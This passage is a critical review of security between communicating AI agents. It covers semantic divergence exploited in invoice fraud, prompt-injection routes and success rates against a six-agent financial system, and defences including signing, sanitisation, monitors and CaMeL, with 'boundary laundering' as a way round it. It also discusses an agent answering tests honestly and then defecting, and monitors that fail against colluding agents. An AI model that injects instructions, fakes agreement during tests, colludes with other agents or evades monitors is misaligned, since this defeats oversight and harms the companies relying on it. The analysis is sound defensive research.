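The framework doesn't measure how often the risks it analyses occur, but developers have seen this one in practice. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a paper on industrial AI agents, describes a platform where nothing kept the agents on the same version of their definitions. One agent could use version 1 of the list of factory stations while another used version 2. The tools also accepted any text as a station's name, so agents could refer to the same place as "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area".

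Reid and colleagues recommend that the companies define key terms in their contract, test their agents together, and agree in advance how to settle disputes. Without this agreement, each company could honestly claim that its own agent had acted correctly. A shared platform can also enforce a common message schema, but according to the framework, agents can still interpret the contents of its fields differently.

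### How an attacker could use the difference

According to Reid and colleagues, OWASP (2025), which publishes software security guidance, identifies semantic divergence in its list of agent risks as something a hostile agent could exploit. Suppose the manufacturer's invoices have a status field that must contain "draft", "authorised" or "cancelled". The manufacturer marks an invoice "authorised" when its own sales team has approved it. The retailer's payments agent thinks "authorised" means that the retailer has approved the payment.

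The retailer may not notice the difference in meaning as long as every invoice is genuine. But a dishonest employee at the manufacturer who notices it can send an "authorised" invoice for lamps that nobody ordered. The payments agent will pay it, because the message comes from a known supplier that is allowed to submit invoices and "authorised" is a permitted value. A prompt injection filter would not flag the message, because it contains no instruction. The status is also true in the manufacturer's sense of the word, which would make the fraud harder to prove. To stop the payment, the retailer's software would have to check the retailer's own records for an approval.

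Kim, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps*, describe the general form of this weakness. Let Φ(A) be what a check establishes about an incoming item A, and R(A) what the receiver needs to be true before it can safely use A. There is a gap when:

Φ(A) ⊭ R(A)

The item can pass a check that works correctly and still be unsafe to use. For the invoice, Φ(A) includes "this supplier sent a permitted status", while R(A) includes "the retailer approved this payment".

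Kim and colleagues analysed 75 real security incidents from 2014 to 2025 and found that 59 of them (78.7%) depended partly on how the receiver interpreted what it received. In the Log4Shell attacks, for example, valid input became harmful when the receiving software logged it. The researchers selected incidents in which the check itself had worked, so the figure doesn't show how common such failures are among all attacks. The incidents also involved conventional software rather than disagreements between agents, but they show that attackers already exploit the fact that valid items can be unsafe.

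### Messages defined by the sender's beliefs

Researchers tried to standardise the meaning of agents' messages long before language models. In the early 1990s, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) labelled each message with a term such as "tell" or "ask-if" to show what the sender was doing. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) later standardised 22 such acts in its own agent communication language. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) explains that each act had an intended effect and formal conditions for sending it.

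FIPA defined these acts in terms of the sender's belief, uncertainty and choice, according to *CoordX Types* (2026). To inform another agent that the lamps had shipped, the sender had to believe it and intend the other agent to believe it too.

In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that no outsider can verify such conditions. If an agent reports that the lamps have shipped when they haven't, it may have broken the standard by lying, or complied with it but been mistaken. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh adds that even full knowledge of how an agent is built doesn't uniquely determine its beliefs and intentions. Two companies that don't share their code therefore can't test whether each other's agents comply.

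These languages had almost the opposite weakness to a modern API. They specified what a message was supposed to mean, but *CoordX Types* points out that neither the original KQML paper nor FIPA's specification of message structure defined how to authenticate a message.

### Messages defined by public commitments

Singh's alternative defines a message by what the sender becomes answerable for. When agent x sends y a message with content p, the message creates a commitment C that others can observe. For an "inform" message this is C(x, y, p), meaning that x is committed to y that p is true. The main commitments are:

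| Message | What the sender is committed to |
|---|---|
| Inform | The content is true, and the sender has reason to know it |
| Request | The receiver has agreed to accept such requests from the sender |
| Promise | The sender will do what it promises, and is able to |
| Permit | The receiver may do it, and the sender has the authority to allow it |

Singh notes that pressing "submit" in an online shop counts as authorising a charge to a credit card, whatever the person intended.

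Under these rules, a supplier that sent the payments agent a "permit" message for a payment would be committed to the claim that it has authority over the retailer's money. The supplier has no such authority, and an auditor could establish this from the contract and the message without asking what anyone believed.

A commitment doesn't prevent a false message, though, because agents can break commitments. It also doesn't settle what the words in p mean. If the manufacturer promises that the lamps will meet the deadline, both companies can agree that it made the promise but disagree about whether the manufacturer kept it. FIPA's messages had a field for naming a shared vocabulary. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) describes this field as naming the problem without solving it.

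Work on language-model agents has returned to public commitments. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) notes that many modern approaches define meaning through observable commitments and explicit protocols. In *CoordX Types*, software computes an agent's obligations from shared records, so the parties don't have to rely on the agent's own claims about them.

### Testing a term on shared events

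In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) propose a test of whether two agents use a word in the same way. The test doesn't need access to either agent's internal workings. It draws on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960), which connects the meaning of an expression with the situations in which a speaker would assent to or dissent from it.

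The test works as follows:

1. Both agents receive the same set of events, such as 120 invoices, each with a public identifier.
2. For each event, each agent gives a verdict on whether the term applies: assent, dissent or neutral.
3. The software records the verdicts in a public ledger that nobody can quietly alter.
4. It counts k, the events on which both agents gave a definite verdict, and c, the number of those on which they contradicted each other.
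5. It certifies the term if the agents contradict each other rarely enough and there are enough events to compare.

The observed contradiction rate, p̂ = c/k, could be low by luck. The software therefore calculates an upper bound on the true rate, known as the Wilson bound:

u = [p̂ + z²/2k + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

The value of z depends on the chosen confidence level and is about 1.645 for 95%. A term passes if u is no higher than a threshold τ. With τ set at 5%, three terms might fare like this:

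| Term | Comparisons (k) | Contradictions (c) | Upper bound (u) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "delivered" | 100 | 1 | 4.4% | Passes |
| "authorised" | 100 | 2 | 5.9% | Fails |
| "refunded" | 50 | 0 | 5.1% | Fails |

The agents agreed on "refunded" in all 50 comparisons, but even with no contradictions, it takes at least 52 comparisons to establish that a term's contradiction rate is below 5%.

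The test also sets a minimum for coverage, so that a term can't pass on a handful of easy cases. Coverage is the share of events on which both agents gave a definite verdict, out of all events on which at least one did. The researchers set the minimum at 10% in their simulations, which seems low for payments, because an agent could avoid contradictions by answering "neutral" to most of the difficult invoices.

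After the test, the agents use only certified terms for decisions that require agreement. They can still use other words for exploration and low-stakes messages. Anyone with access to the ledger can repeat the calculation and trace a disagreement to a particular event.

The 95% confidence applies to each term separately. A term with a true contradiction rate above 5% has at most about a 5% chance of passing, so a company that tested 200 such terms might certify as many as ten by luck.

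### What the experiments measured

Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated two agents with six colour words. Each run had 1,000 events, of which 400 were for certification and the rest for measuring the results:

| Difference between the agents' meanings | Contradictions with all terms | Contradictions with certified terms | Average number of terms certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, apart from random noise | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
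| Some terms differ | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Meanings are random | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

Certification reduced contradictions by 72% when some terms differed and by 96% when the meanings were random. The lowest contradiction rate to expect is about 2%, because the researchers randomly flipped 1% of verdicts to imitate the variability of real models.

The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds. In 95 of the 100 runs with random meanings, no term passed, so the agents had no certified vocabulary in which to disagree. Rejecting every term is correct when agents don't understand each other, but it means the test prevents errors mostly by stopping the agents from communicating. The test also removed more than a third of the vocabulary, on average, from agents with identical meanings, presumably because of noise and limited data.

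The team then tried the method on language models. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to moderate content, each on 150 examples with a different mix of labels. Two of the six terms passed at a threshold of 6%. "Benign" had no contradictions and "sensitive" had 2%. On 50 new events, contradictions fell from 5.3% with all six terms to 2.6% with only the two that passed.

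The test was very small, since two terms and 50 events give at most 100 comparisons if the models judged each pair once. The 2.6% therefore represents only one or two contradictions. The terms that failed were "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate". Moderation agents need words like "harmful" and "escalate" most, so someone would have to define those terms more precisely before two such agents could work together.

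### When a meaning drifts

A certificate can go out of date when a developer updates one of the models or the agents start handling different cases. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore repeat the test periodically on recent events and withdraw any term that no longer passes. They call this recertification.

In a 50-round simulation, one agent's meaning was changed in round 10. When the certified list of terms stayed the same, the contradiction rate for its terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Recertification brought the rate back to about 2%, but the list shrank from an average of 4.4 terms to 3.5.

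The agents can recover a lost term by renegotiating it. The agent with more definite verdicts on record sets the meaning, the other adopts it, and both take the test again. In the simulation, this brought the list back up to 4.0 terms. The researchers describe renegotiation as only a sketch, and its rule could work badly between companies. For example, the manufacturer isn't entitled to decide what counts as the retailer's approval just because its agent has judged far more invoices than the retailer's.

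### Compounds, larger groups and dishonest answers

The test certifies single terms, so two agents could agree on "high" and on "risk" but disagree about "high-risk". A term such as "sensitive" may also mean different things in medicine and politics, so the test events need to cover every setting where the agents will use it. Even then, an agent's interpretation depends on its context, so a planted record could change how it applies a certified term.

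The method also covers only two agents at a time. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 agents would need 190 sets of comparisons. Testing fewer pairs weakens the guarantee. If agents A and B contradict each other on 5% of events, and B and C on another 5%, A and C could contradict each other on 10%, even when all three always give definite verdicts.

The test's most serious security limit is that it depends on the agents answering honestly. The manufacturer's agent could judge every test invoice by the retailer's meaning of "authorised", get the term certified, and then return to its own meaning when a large invoice is due. Reid and colleagues describe a similar strategy in negotiations as "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust and then defects when the stakes are highest.

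More testing can reduce the other problems, because honest agents reveal their disagreements when tested with the right compound, setting or partner. But a dishonest agent can pass any number of tests it recognises. Its false answers also produce a certificate, which gives the retailer a reason to check the agent's later messages less carefully.

Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could fake agreement but think this is unlikely with current systems, because the agent would have to recognise the test, predict how its answers affect its later access, stay consistent and then change its behaviour. This assumes that the model does the planning. A person who controls the agent could instead use ordinary software to detect requests for a verdict and send them to a second model set up to give the retailer's answers. The researchers suggest testing at unpredictable times and with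 unseen events, which would help only if the test requests looked the same as normal work.

The ledger remains useful even if an agent lies. Suppose the manufacturer's agent has recorded a verdict that an invoice without the retailer's approval is not "authorised". If the agent later marks such an invoice "authorised", the retailer can point to the contradiction, much as it could with Singh's commitments. This helps recover the money but doesn't stop the payment.

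### Asking before acting

People usually settle an unclear request by asking about it. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a travel agent who is asked for a flight to Springfield and replies, "Which Springfield?" They compared 18 agent protocols and found explicit support for clarification in only a few, including A2A, Agora and PXP, and little or none in MCP. In A2A, an agent can pause a task to ask the client for more information.

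The protocol can carry the question, but the model has to decide whether to ask it. A sensible rule is to ask when:

q × L > a

Here q is the agent's estimate of the chance that it has misunderstood, L is the loss if it has, and a is the cost of asking. When two Springfields are likely, q is large and the agent asks. In the lamp example, the manufacturer's agent sees nothing unusual about the date or the field it is in, so q is close to zero and the agent ships the lamps late without asking.

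Confirmation works better for misunderstandings that neither side notices. Before accepting the order, the manufacturer's agent could restate it more explicitly, saying that 500 lamps will leave the factory on 30 June and arrive around 7 July. The retailer's agent can then compare the arrival date with the date it needs the lamps. The extra message is probably worth the delay for a large order, but not for every routine exchange.

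Neither clarification nor confirmation protects against a dishonest partner. If the payments agent asks the manufacturer whether the invoice is authorised, the manufacturer can falsely answer yes. The payments agent has to ask the retailer's finance team instead, which has the authority to approve the payment. Questions can also be part of an attack, as they were in Unit 42's demonstrations.

### Replacing free text with typed fields

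Companies can also avoid some misunderstandings by replacing free text with typed fields, such as dates or choices from a list. Yuan and colleagues recommend going beyond basic types to include units, identifiers and time zones. For the examples in this section, that would remove some ambiguities and leave others:

| Free text | Typed replacement | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
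| "by the end of June" | Date, time and time zone | The exact moment | Whether the goods must leave or arrive by then |
| "North Machining Area" | Identifier from a shared register | Which of several names to use | Whether both agents have the same version of the register |
| "this one's been authorised" | A status from a fixed list | The permitted wording | Who approved what, and with what authority |

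More specific fields can resolve much of the ambiguity in the last column. The order could have separate fields for the dispatch and arrival dates, and each message could give the version of the register it uses. Instead of a status, the invoice could contain an approval number that the retailer's software can look up in the retailer's own system. A false number would fail the lookup, whatever the manufacturer meant by "authorised".

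Someone still has to define the fields and how they relate. *Semantic Network Management* (2026) found that published schemas for 5G networks contain identifiers for things but not the links between them. Adding those links helped AI agents most with large collections of data and questions involving several specifications. The paper leaves open whether this benefit holds for real data from several vendors.

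Typed fields also help against attackers, as Abdelnabi and colleagues showed in travel-booking tests. Some researchers would replace almost all natural language between agents. In *G2CP* (2026), agents exchange operations on a shared graph of facts. *CBCL* (2026) uses a restricted formal language in which agents can propose and adopt new vocabulary through ordinary messages, so the terms don't all have to be listed in advance.

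Most business messages keep at least one text field, because designers can't predict everything people will need to say. The lamp order might have a field for delivery notes. Someone could use it to report that the warehouse lift is broken, but an attacker could use it to claim that the order was already approved under last year's contract. Both notes are valid strings, and the attacker's can change how the model treats a correct date or price. The retailer could show the notes only to warehouse staff, but then its agent would book the delivery without the information about the lift.

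## Four defences tested on a six-agent system

Typed fields limit what a message between agents can mean, but most messages still contain some free text that the receiving agent's model has to read. A company that wants to protect that agent will probably start with published security advice. In December 2025, OWASP released a list of the ten most critical risks for AI agents, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The seventh risk, ASI07, is insecure communication between agents.

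The list is thorough compared with the alternatives. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to groups of agents, and OWASP's agent security work came first, with 65.3% coverage. (A language model drafted the threats and an expert reviewed them, so the exact percentage shouldn't carry much weight.)

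### Identity, form and meaning in OWASP's advice

Velida, in *Preventing Insecure Inter-Agent Communication in AI Agents*, quotes the nine recommendations in ASI07. The table splits one of them, on protecting messages, into two rows:

| Recommendation | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Encrypt channels and have both agents authenticate | Identity |
| Sign messages, with hashes of the message and its context | Identity, and whether anyone altered the message |
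| Scan for hidden instructions and compare a message with its original intent | Meaning |
| Use single-use numbers and timestamps | Whether the message is a repeat |
| Enforce rules on protocols and capabilities at gateways | Identity and form |
| Pad messages and vary their timing | Nothing; this hides traffic patterns from eavesdroppers |
| Accept only approved protocol versions | Form |
| Authenticate discovery and routing messages | Identity and, briefly, intent |
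| Use registries and signed Agent Cards | Identity |
| Use typed, versioned message schemas | Form |

Most of this advice concerns agents' identity and the form of their messages. OWASP acknowledges that typed schemas help with structure but "semantic divergence across agents remains an inherent challenge", so it concentrates on integrity, provenance and controlled communication.

The checks on meaning are also the hardest to turn into software. Velida, a developer, wrote sample code for a hypothetical health app with three agents. When one agent asks for sleep data, the meaning check confirms that the reply has a sleep data field and isn't suspiciously long, so a false sleep score would pass. Velida acknowledges that the code doesn't look for injected instructions.

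Hashing the context ties a message to the conversation the sender wrote it in, but the hash can't cover the receiver's own memory or private documents.

John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the OWASP list, gives an example of ASI07 that identity checks are well suited to stopping. In the slides for *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), an attacker registers a fake A2A agent with a copied description, and other agents send it their messages. Identity checks would help much less against the attacks involving the ServiceNow ticket or Unit 42's research assistant, because every agent in those attacks was genuine. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, names real incidents for six of the ten risks, but none for ASI07.

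### Fourteen routes into one system

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested four defences that resemble much of OWASP's advice. Their system has six agents that analyse financial documents. An orchestrator divides the work, a retrieval agent reads company filings, a code agent runs calculations, and a compliance agent checks the results against regulations. The other two are an analysis agent and an output agent.

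The attacker can write text that at least one agent will read, such as a document or a database record, but doesn't control any of the agents. An attack succeeds if an agent acts outside its permitted scope, for example by leaking data or skipping a compliance check. At the start, the system's only protection was a set of standing instructions that told the agents to reject unauthorised requests:

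| Group | Routes and success rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, through the user's request | Override the orchestrator's instructions (22%); imitate a system message (18%); redefine the task partway through (16%) | 19% |
| Indirect, through tool outputs | Poison a document (48%); poison an outside service's reply (44%); add fields with instructions to a tool's output (38%); poison a tool's description (42%) | 43% |
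| Between agents | Put instructions in an agent's reply (36%); push the receiver's standing instructions out of its context with a very long reply (28%); imitate a system message (34%); request work from agents outside the intended chain (26%) | 31% |
| Cascading, through the orchestrator | Send work to the wrong agent (32%); corrupt the combined result (28%); keep a compromised job running (24%) | 28% |

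According to Paul and Nandy, the rate for tool outputs is high because the retrieval and code agents read many kinds of outside text, in which an instruction can blend in.

### What the defences do

Message signing attaches a signature and a provenance record to every message between agents. The record lists the agent that wrote the message, the task it was doing and any earlier contributors. Receiving agents quarantine unsigned messages.

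Sanitisation inspects everything that enters or leaves an agent. It compares the structure with a schema, limits the length, and uses a small classifier to distinguish data from instructions.

Role limits apply ordinary authorization to each agent separately, giving it access tokens only for the tools its job requires. The retrieval agent can search documents but can't run code, and an API gateway enforces this regardless of what the agent's model outputs.

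Anomaly detection starts with a map of which agents normally write to which others, and in what order. A monitoring agent then flags unexpected recipients, unusual volumes and odd content.

Paul and Nandy tested each defence separately and then all four together. These are the attack success rates:

| Defence | Direct | Indirect | Between agents | Cascading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
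| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitisation | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Role limits | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The paper's headline percentages are relative falls in these rates. Signing reduced injection between agents by 91%, from 31% to 2.8%, and sanitisation reduced indirect injection by 78%. Anomaly detection reduced the success rate of cascading attempts by 84%, from 28% to 4.5%. Paul and Nandy describe this as catching 84% of cascading attempts, but the figure isn't the share of all attempts that the detector flagged, since 72% failed without it.

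The paper reports that role limits eliminated privilege escalation, meaning that no agent in the tests used a tool outside its role. It doesn't give the number of attempts. An agent can still misuse the tools its role allows, which would explain why 34% of indirect attacks succeeded with role limits in place.

According to the paper, the four defences together reduced overall success from 31.2% to 4.2%. The table gives a lower figure. Weighting each group by its number of routes:

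(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2%

The defences look slightly better by this calculation, but the mismatch is a reason to treat the paper's decimal places with caution.

### How signing could stop an injection

A signature protects against an attacker who intercepts and rewrites messages between agents, like the one described in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*. Paul and Nandy's attacker can only supply text for an agent to read, and the agent then writes the harmful message itself.

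Suppose a poisoned filing leads the retrieval agent to include an instruction in its reply to the orchestrator. Paul and Nandy argue correctly that injected instructions can't forge signatures, but this attack doesn't need a forged one, because the retrieval agent's software puts a valid signature on the reply as usual.

Under this threat model, signing should mainly stop text falsely attributed to another sender. For instance, a passage that imitates a system message would lose its effect if the software identified senders by their signatures rather than by formatting.

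The provenance record could be more useful than the signature because it could show that an outside document had influenced a message. In tests for *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), one agent passed an untrusted instruction to another through a channel that recorded the instruction's source, and the software blocked the second agent's sensitive action. The software didn't protect against text that an agent paraphrased and sent through an unrecorded channel. Paul and Nandy may have used provenance in a similar way, but the only rule they describe for receivers is to verify signatures and quarantine unsigned messages.

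Alternatively, they may have placed the harmful messages directly in the channel, without using the agents' signing software. A signature check would then catch nearly all of them, but the test would have given the attacker a power that the threat model excludes. The paper doesn't explain how the messages got there.

The very long replies make the 91% reduction harder to explain, because signing a reply doesn't shorten it. If signing had stopped the other three routes completely and left this one at 28%, the group's average would have been 7%. For the average to reach 2.8%, the success rate for long replies must have fallen to 11.2% or less. Sanitisation includes a length limit meant for this attack, yet the group's rate stayed at 31% with that defence.

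A more convincing test would have an agent read the poisoned text, write the message and sign it with its own key. Any reduction would then have to come from the provenance record or from the receiving agent's judgement.

### How far the results apply

Paul and Nandy tried 50 attack texts on each of the 14 routes, for 700 attempts in total. Poisoned documents succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts (48%), so the true rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 61%. Each group has 150 or 200 attempts, and chance alone can't explain a fall from 31% to 2.8%. But the attempts aren't fully independent, because the researchers made many of the texts by changing names and formatting in a template.

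Some results also don't correspond to whole numbers of successful attacks. For example, 1.2% of 200 attempts is 2.4. The researchers may have averaged several runs, but they don't say so.

The researchers ran every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported the highest rate among the three for each route. This is a reasonable way to estimate the worst case, but no single model necessarily failed 31.2% of the time. Newer models may resist these attacks better.

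The 67% of agents described as vulnerable in the abstract are four of the six. The table of routes lists the orchestrator and the retrieval, code and analysis agents as targets. Two routes could target any agent, but none is listed as specifically targeting the compliance or output agent. The 67% may therefore reflect where the researchers aimed their attacks, and it doesn't estimate how many agents are vulnerable in other companies' systems.

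Attack success rates can vary greatly from one system to another. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports that undefended attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time in the researchers' own tests, 4.3% in the AgentDojo benchmark, and 87.5% in 16 cases with poisoned tool descriptions. Low rates also have different causes. Some attacks in AgentDojo failed because the model resisted them, so they might work on a more compliant model with the same defence.

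*Architecture matters for multi agent security* reports that the same model given the same harmful task could refuse or comply depending only on how the agents were organised. A benchmark such as *TAMAS*, which covers ten models and three ways for agents to interact, would be a better basis for general claims than one six-agent system.

### The effect on normal work

The defences add little delay. Signing takes 3 milliseconds per message and sanitisation takes 12, which adds 225 milliseconds to a job with 15 messages, or 4.7% of its usual time. Anomaly detection runs in parallel, so it adds no delay, but an agent might act on a message before the detector flags it. The detector can only read messages, so another component has to block them.

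False alarms could cost more. The sanitiser's classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of legitimate content. If it makes one independent decision on each of the 15 messages, the chance of at least one false alarm in a job is:

1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁵ ≈ 29%

The real figure could be lower if false alarms cluster in a few unusual jobs, or higher if the classifier checks each message twice, once when an agent sends it and again when the next agent receives it. Paul and Nandy don't report how many jobs the system completed correctly with the defences on, so the harm to normal work is unknown.

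*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports how defences affect an agent's normal tool choices. With no defence, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini chose an attacker's tool in 6.5% of 400 cases. A filter for suspicious keywords reduced this to 4.25% but allowed only 45% of the agent's normal choices. A safety instruction in the prompt also reduced it to 4.25%, without blocking any normal choices. A list of trusted tools stopped every attack and allowed all normal choices. The test somewhat favoured the list, because the cases gave clear information about which tools were trustworthy.

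### Messages that are harmful only in context

Paul and Nandy's sanitiser checks the content of a message for instructions. Some harmful messages contain nothing unusual to detect, like the earlier request to go ahead with the agreed transfer to the printer. In the six-agent system, the analysis agent might tell the code agent to "use the restated revenue figure". The calculation will be right if the code agent's context contains a correction from a genuine filing, and wrong if an attacker has planted a document with a false figure.

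A filter that processes only this message has to treat both cases alike. The message also has a valid signature, a normal length and the usual recipient, so it passes the other message checks too. The sanitiser missed the attack earlier, when the planted document entered the system, because the classifier checks for instructions and the document contains a false number but no instruction.

*ARGUS* (2026) defines this kind of attack as context-aware prompt injection. The attacker tailors the text to the task in progress and places it in material the agent needs for its next decision, such as a message from another agent.

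A stricter filter would interfere with ordinary delegation, because agents constantly give one another instructions. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that a defence can't fully separate data from instructions without breaking the work it is supposed to protect. For example, a system that prevented outside claims from affecting an agent's actions would also make the agent ignore a genuine approval.

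### The cost of reading the whole context

A filter can distinguish the two revenue cases only if it also reads the context, and that takes more computing. Suppose a conversation has n messages, each with an average length of L. A filter that reads each message once processes nL. A filter that rereads the whole conversation whenever a message arrives processes:

L + 2L + … + nL = n(n + 1)L / 2

For 15 messages, the total is 120L instead of 15L, eight times as much. Storing the results of earlier processing can reduce the work. But the filter also needs the agent's standing instructions, documents and memory, which may be much longer than the conversation.

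Checking only before actions that would change something would also save work. In ARGUS's definition of a defence, the check comes just before such an action. If only two of the 15 messages led to one, a filter would have to read the context only twice.

A filter that covers all six agents also needs access to the confidential material each one holds, so anyone who breaks into the filter could get all of it. If the filter is itself a language model, the text it inspects may contain instructions aimed at the filter.

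Even a filter with the right information can misjudge it. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared a monitor that sees one action at a time with a guardian agent that also sees the history. These defences reduced the attack's success rate by 60 percentage points when one agent in a group of coding agents was compromised, but neither gave measurable protection when agents secretly worked together. None of the four defences tested worked against every type of attack. The monitor in the compromised-agent tests was GPT-5 Nano, a small model overseeing the more capable GPT-5.4, so a stronger monitor might do better at a higher cost.

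### Filters against attackers who adapt

When an attack text failed, Paul and Nandy revised it until it was more likely to get past the standing instructions. They didn't revise it to get past the four new defences, so the 4.2% applies to attackers who don't know about those defences or don't adapt to them.

Many filters perform much worse once attackers adapt to them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks designed around each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a classifier built to detect injections blocked every fixed attack on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Attacks also tended to work better when the user's request was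 vague, which is another reason for agents to state their requests explicitly.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that frontier models were still vulnerable to prompt injection. It used a group of agents that shared notes as they searched for attacks that worked. More capable models appeared to be better at coordinating such a search, so progress in AI may help attackers as well as defenders.

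The filter in *GuardrailAgent* (2026), however, held up against its developers' own adaptive tests. When they repeatedly replaced words with synonyms, the prompts got past one component more often, but the filter as a whole detected more of them. These tests used standard injection patterns and simple rewording, which are weaker than attacks designed for a particular defence. And because the filter targets jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden output from a model, the result may not apply to messages between agents.

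An attacker who knew Paul and Nandy's defences could try to avoid three of them by changing the text. The attacker could present an instruction as a fact, get a genuine agent to repeat and sign it, and keep to the usual route between agents. The gateway enforces the fourth defence, role limits, without reading the text, so no wording can get the retrieval agent a token for running code. An attacker can still try to misuse the tools that agent does have.

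*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* similarly calls prompt injection in an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem". But it warns that researchers have mostly tested the newer defences, which restrict an agent's actions, against fixed sets of attacks, as they did with the earlier filters.

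## Limiting what a message can trigger, whatever it says

In the six-agent system that Paul and Nandy tested, the gateway never gave the retrieval agent a token for running code, so no wording could get it one. Other researchers have built whole defences on this principle. They assume any text may be hostile and restrict what it can trigger, so the protection holds even when the text misleads a model.

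The main example is CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses an agent's actions. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

### Planning before reading

CaMeL divides an agent into two language models and an interpreter, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* The planning model reads the user's request and the tools' descriptions, then writes a short Python program to carry out the request. It never receives what the tools return. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text when the program needs a summary or a detail from it, but has no tools. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a security policy before each tool call.

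An ordinary agent's action is F(m, c), so an attacker who writes any part of the message or the context can influence it. For CaMeL, let u be the user's request, d the data that tools return, and P the planning model, which writes a program π:

π = P(u) and actions = π(d)

The data can change the program's values and determine which branch runs, but it can't add a step, because the program was complete before any model read the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. An attacker can still influence which branch runs. For example, if the program pays overdue invoices today and schedules the rest, a false due date can bring a payment forward.

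### An invoice passed between two agents

Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent to pay the printing firm's latest invoice if it is for less than £5,000. The agent's planning model writes a program that fetches the invoice, has the quarantined model extract the details, checks that the amount is under £5,000, and asks the payments agent to pay. The payments agent also runs CaMeL and treats the purchasing agent as its user, so its own planning model reads the request and writes a second program.

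The simplest way to write that request is to put the invoice's details into a sentence. If the invoice also contains an instruction to send the company's supplier list to an outsider, the instruction may end up in the sentence too. The payments agent's planning model would then process it as part of a trusted request and could add a step that sends the list, even though both agents had followed CaMeL's rules.

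Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and demonstrate it with three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack, and the applicant database contained a hostile instruction. The orchestrator put the summary into its request to a notification agent, which also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

The researchers prove that the weakness is general, provided the agents are flexible enough to use one tool's result in a request to another. Suppose one agent in a hierarchy has a tool that returns untrusted text. If there is an agent below it, it can put the text into a request to that agent. If there is only an agent above it, the agent above can put its answer into the next request. In both cases, untrusted text can influence a plan.

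Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model reads the message but can't see inside the variables, which its program uses later. The interpreter refuses any message that depends on a tool's output. In the invoice example, the values would have these restrictions:

| Value | Source | Allowed in the message? | Allowed as the destination account? |
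|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay the supplier the amount supplied" | Plan written from the user's request | Yes | Not applicable |
| £4,200 | Invoice | No, only as a variable | Not applicable |
| Account ending 902 | Invoice | No, only as a variable | No |
| Account ending 318 | Company's supplier records | No, only as a variable | Yes |

Multi-CaMeL's two channels enforce the third column, but someone at the company has to write a policy to enforce the last one. A false account number doesn't add a step to the program, so without that policy the payments agent could still pay the account ending 902.

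A simple check against supplier records would also reject that account. Tracking sources helps more when no list of correct values exists. For a one-off delivery, for example, the policy can require that the address came from the user.

### CaMeL's results and costs

To test multi-CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions, so that an orchestrator shared the work among specialist agents. They ran 949 attacks on each model and set-up:

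| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Running CaMeL in each agent stopped nearly every attack, and all those that remained were boundary laundering. An attacker who knew about this weakness could probably do better than the benchmark's attacks did. GPT-5.5 resisted all the benchmark's attacks with neither defence in place, so its row provides no evidence about either one.

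The researchers ran these tests without security policies. The zeros therefore support the claim that text can't add actions, but they don't show that the agents used correct values.

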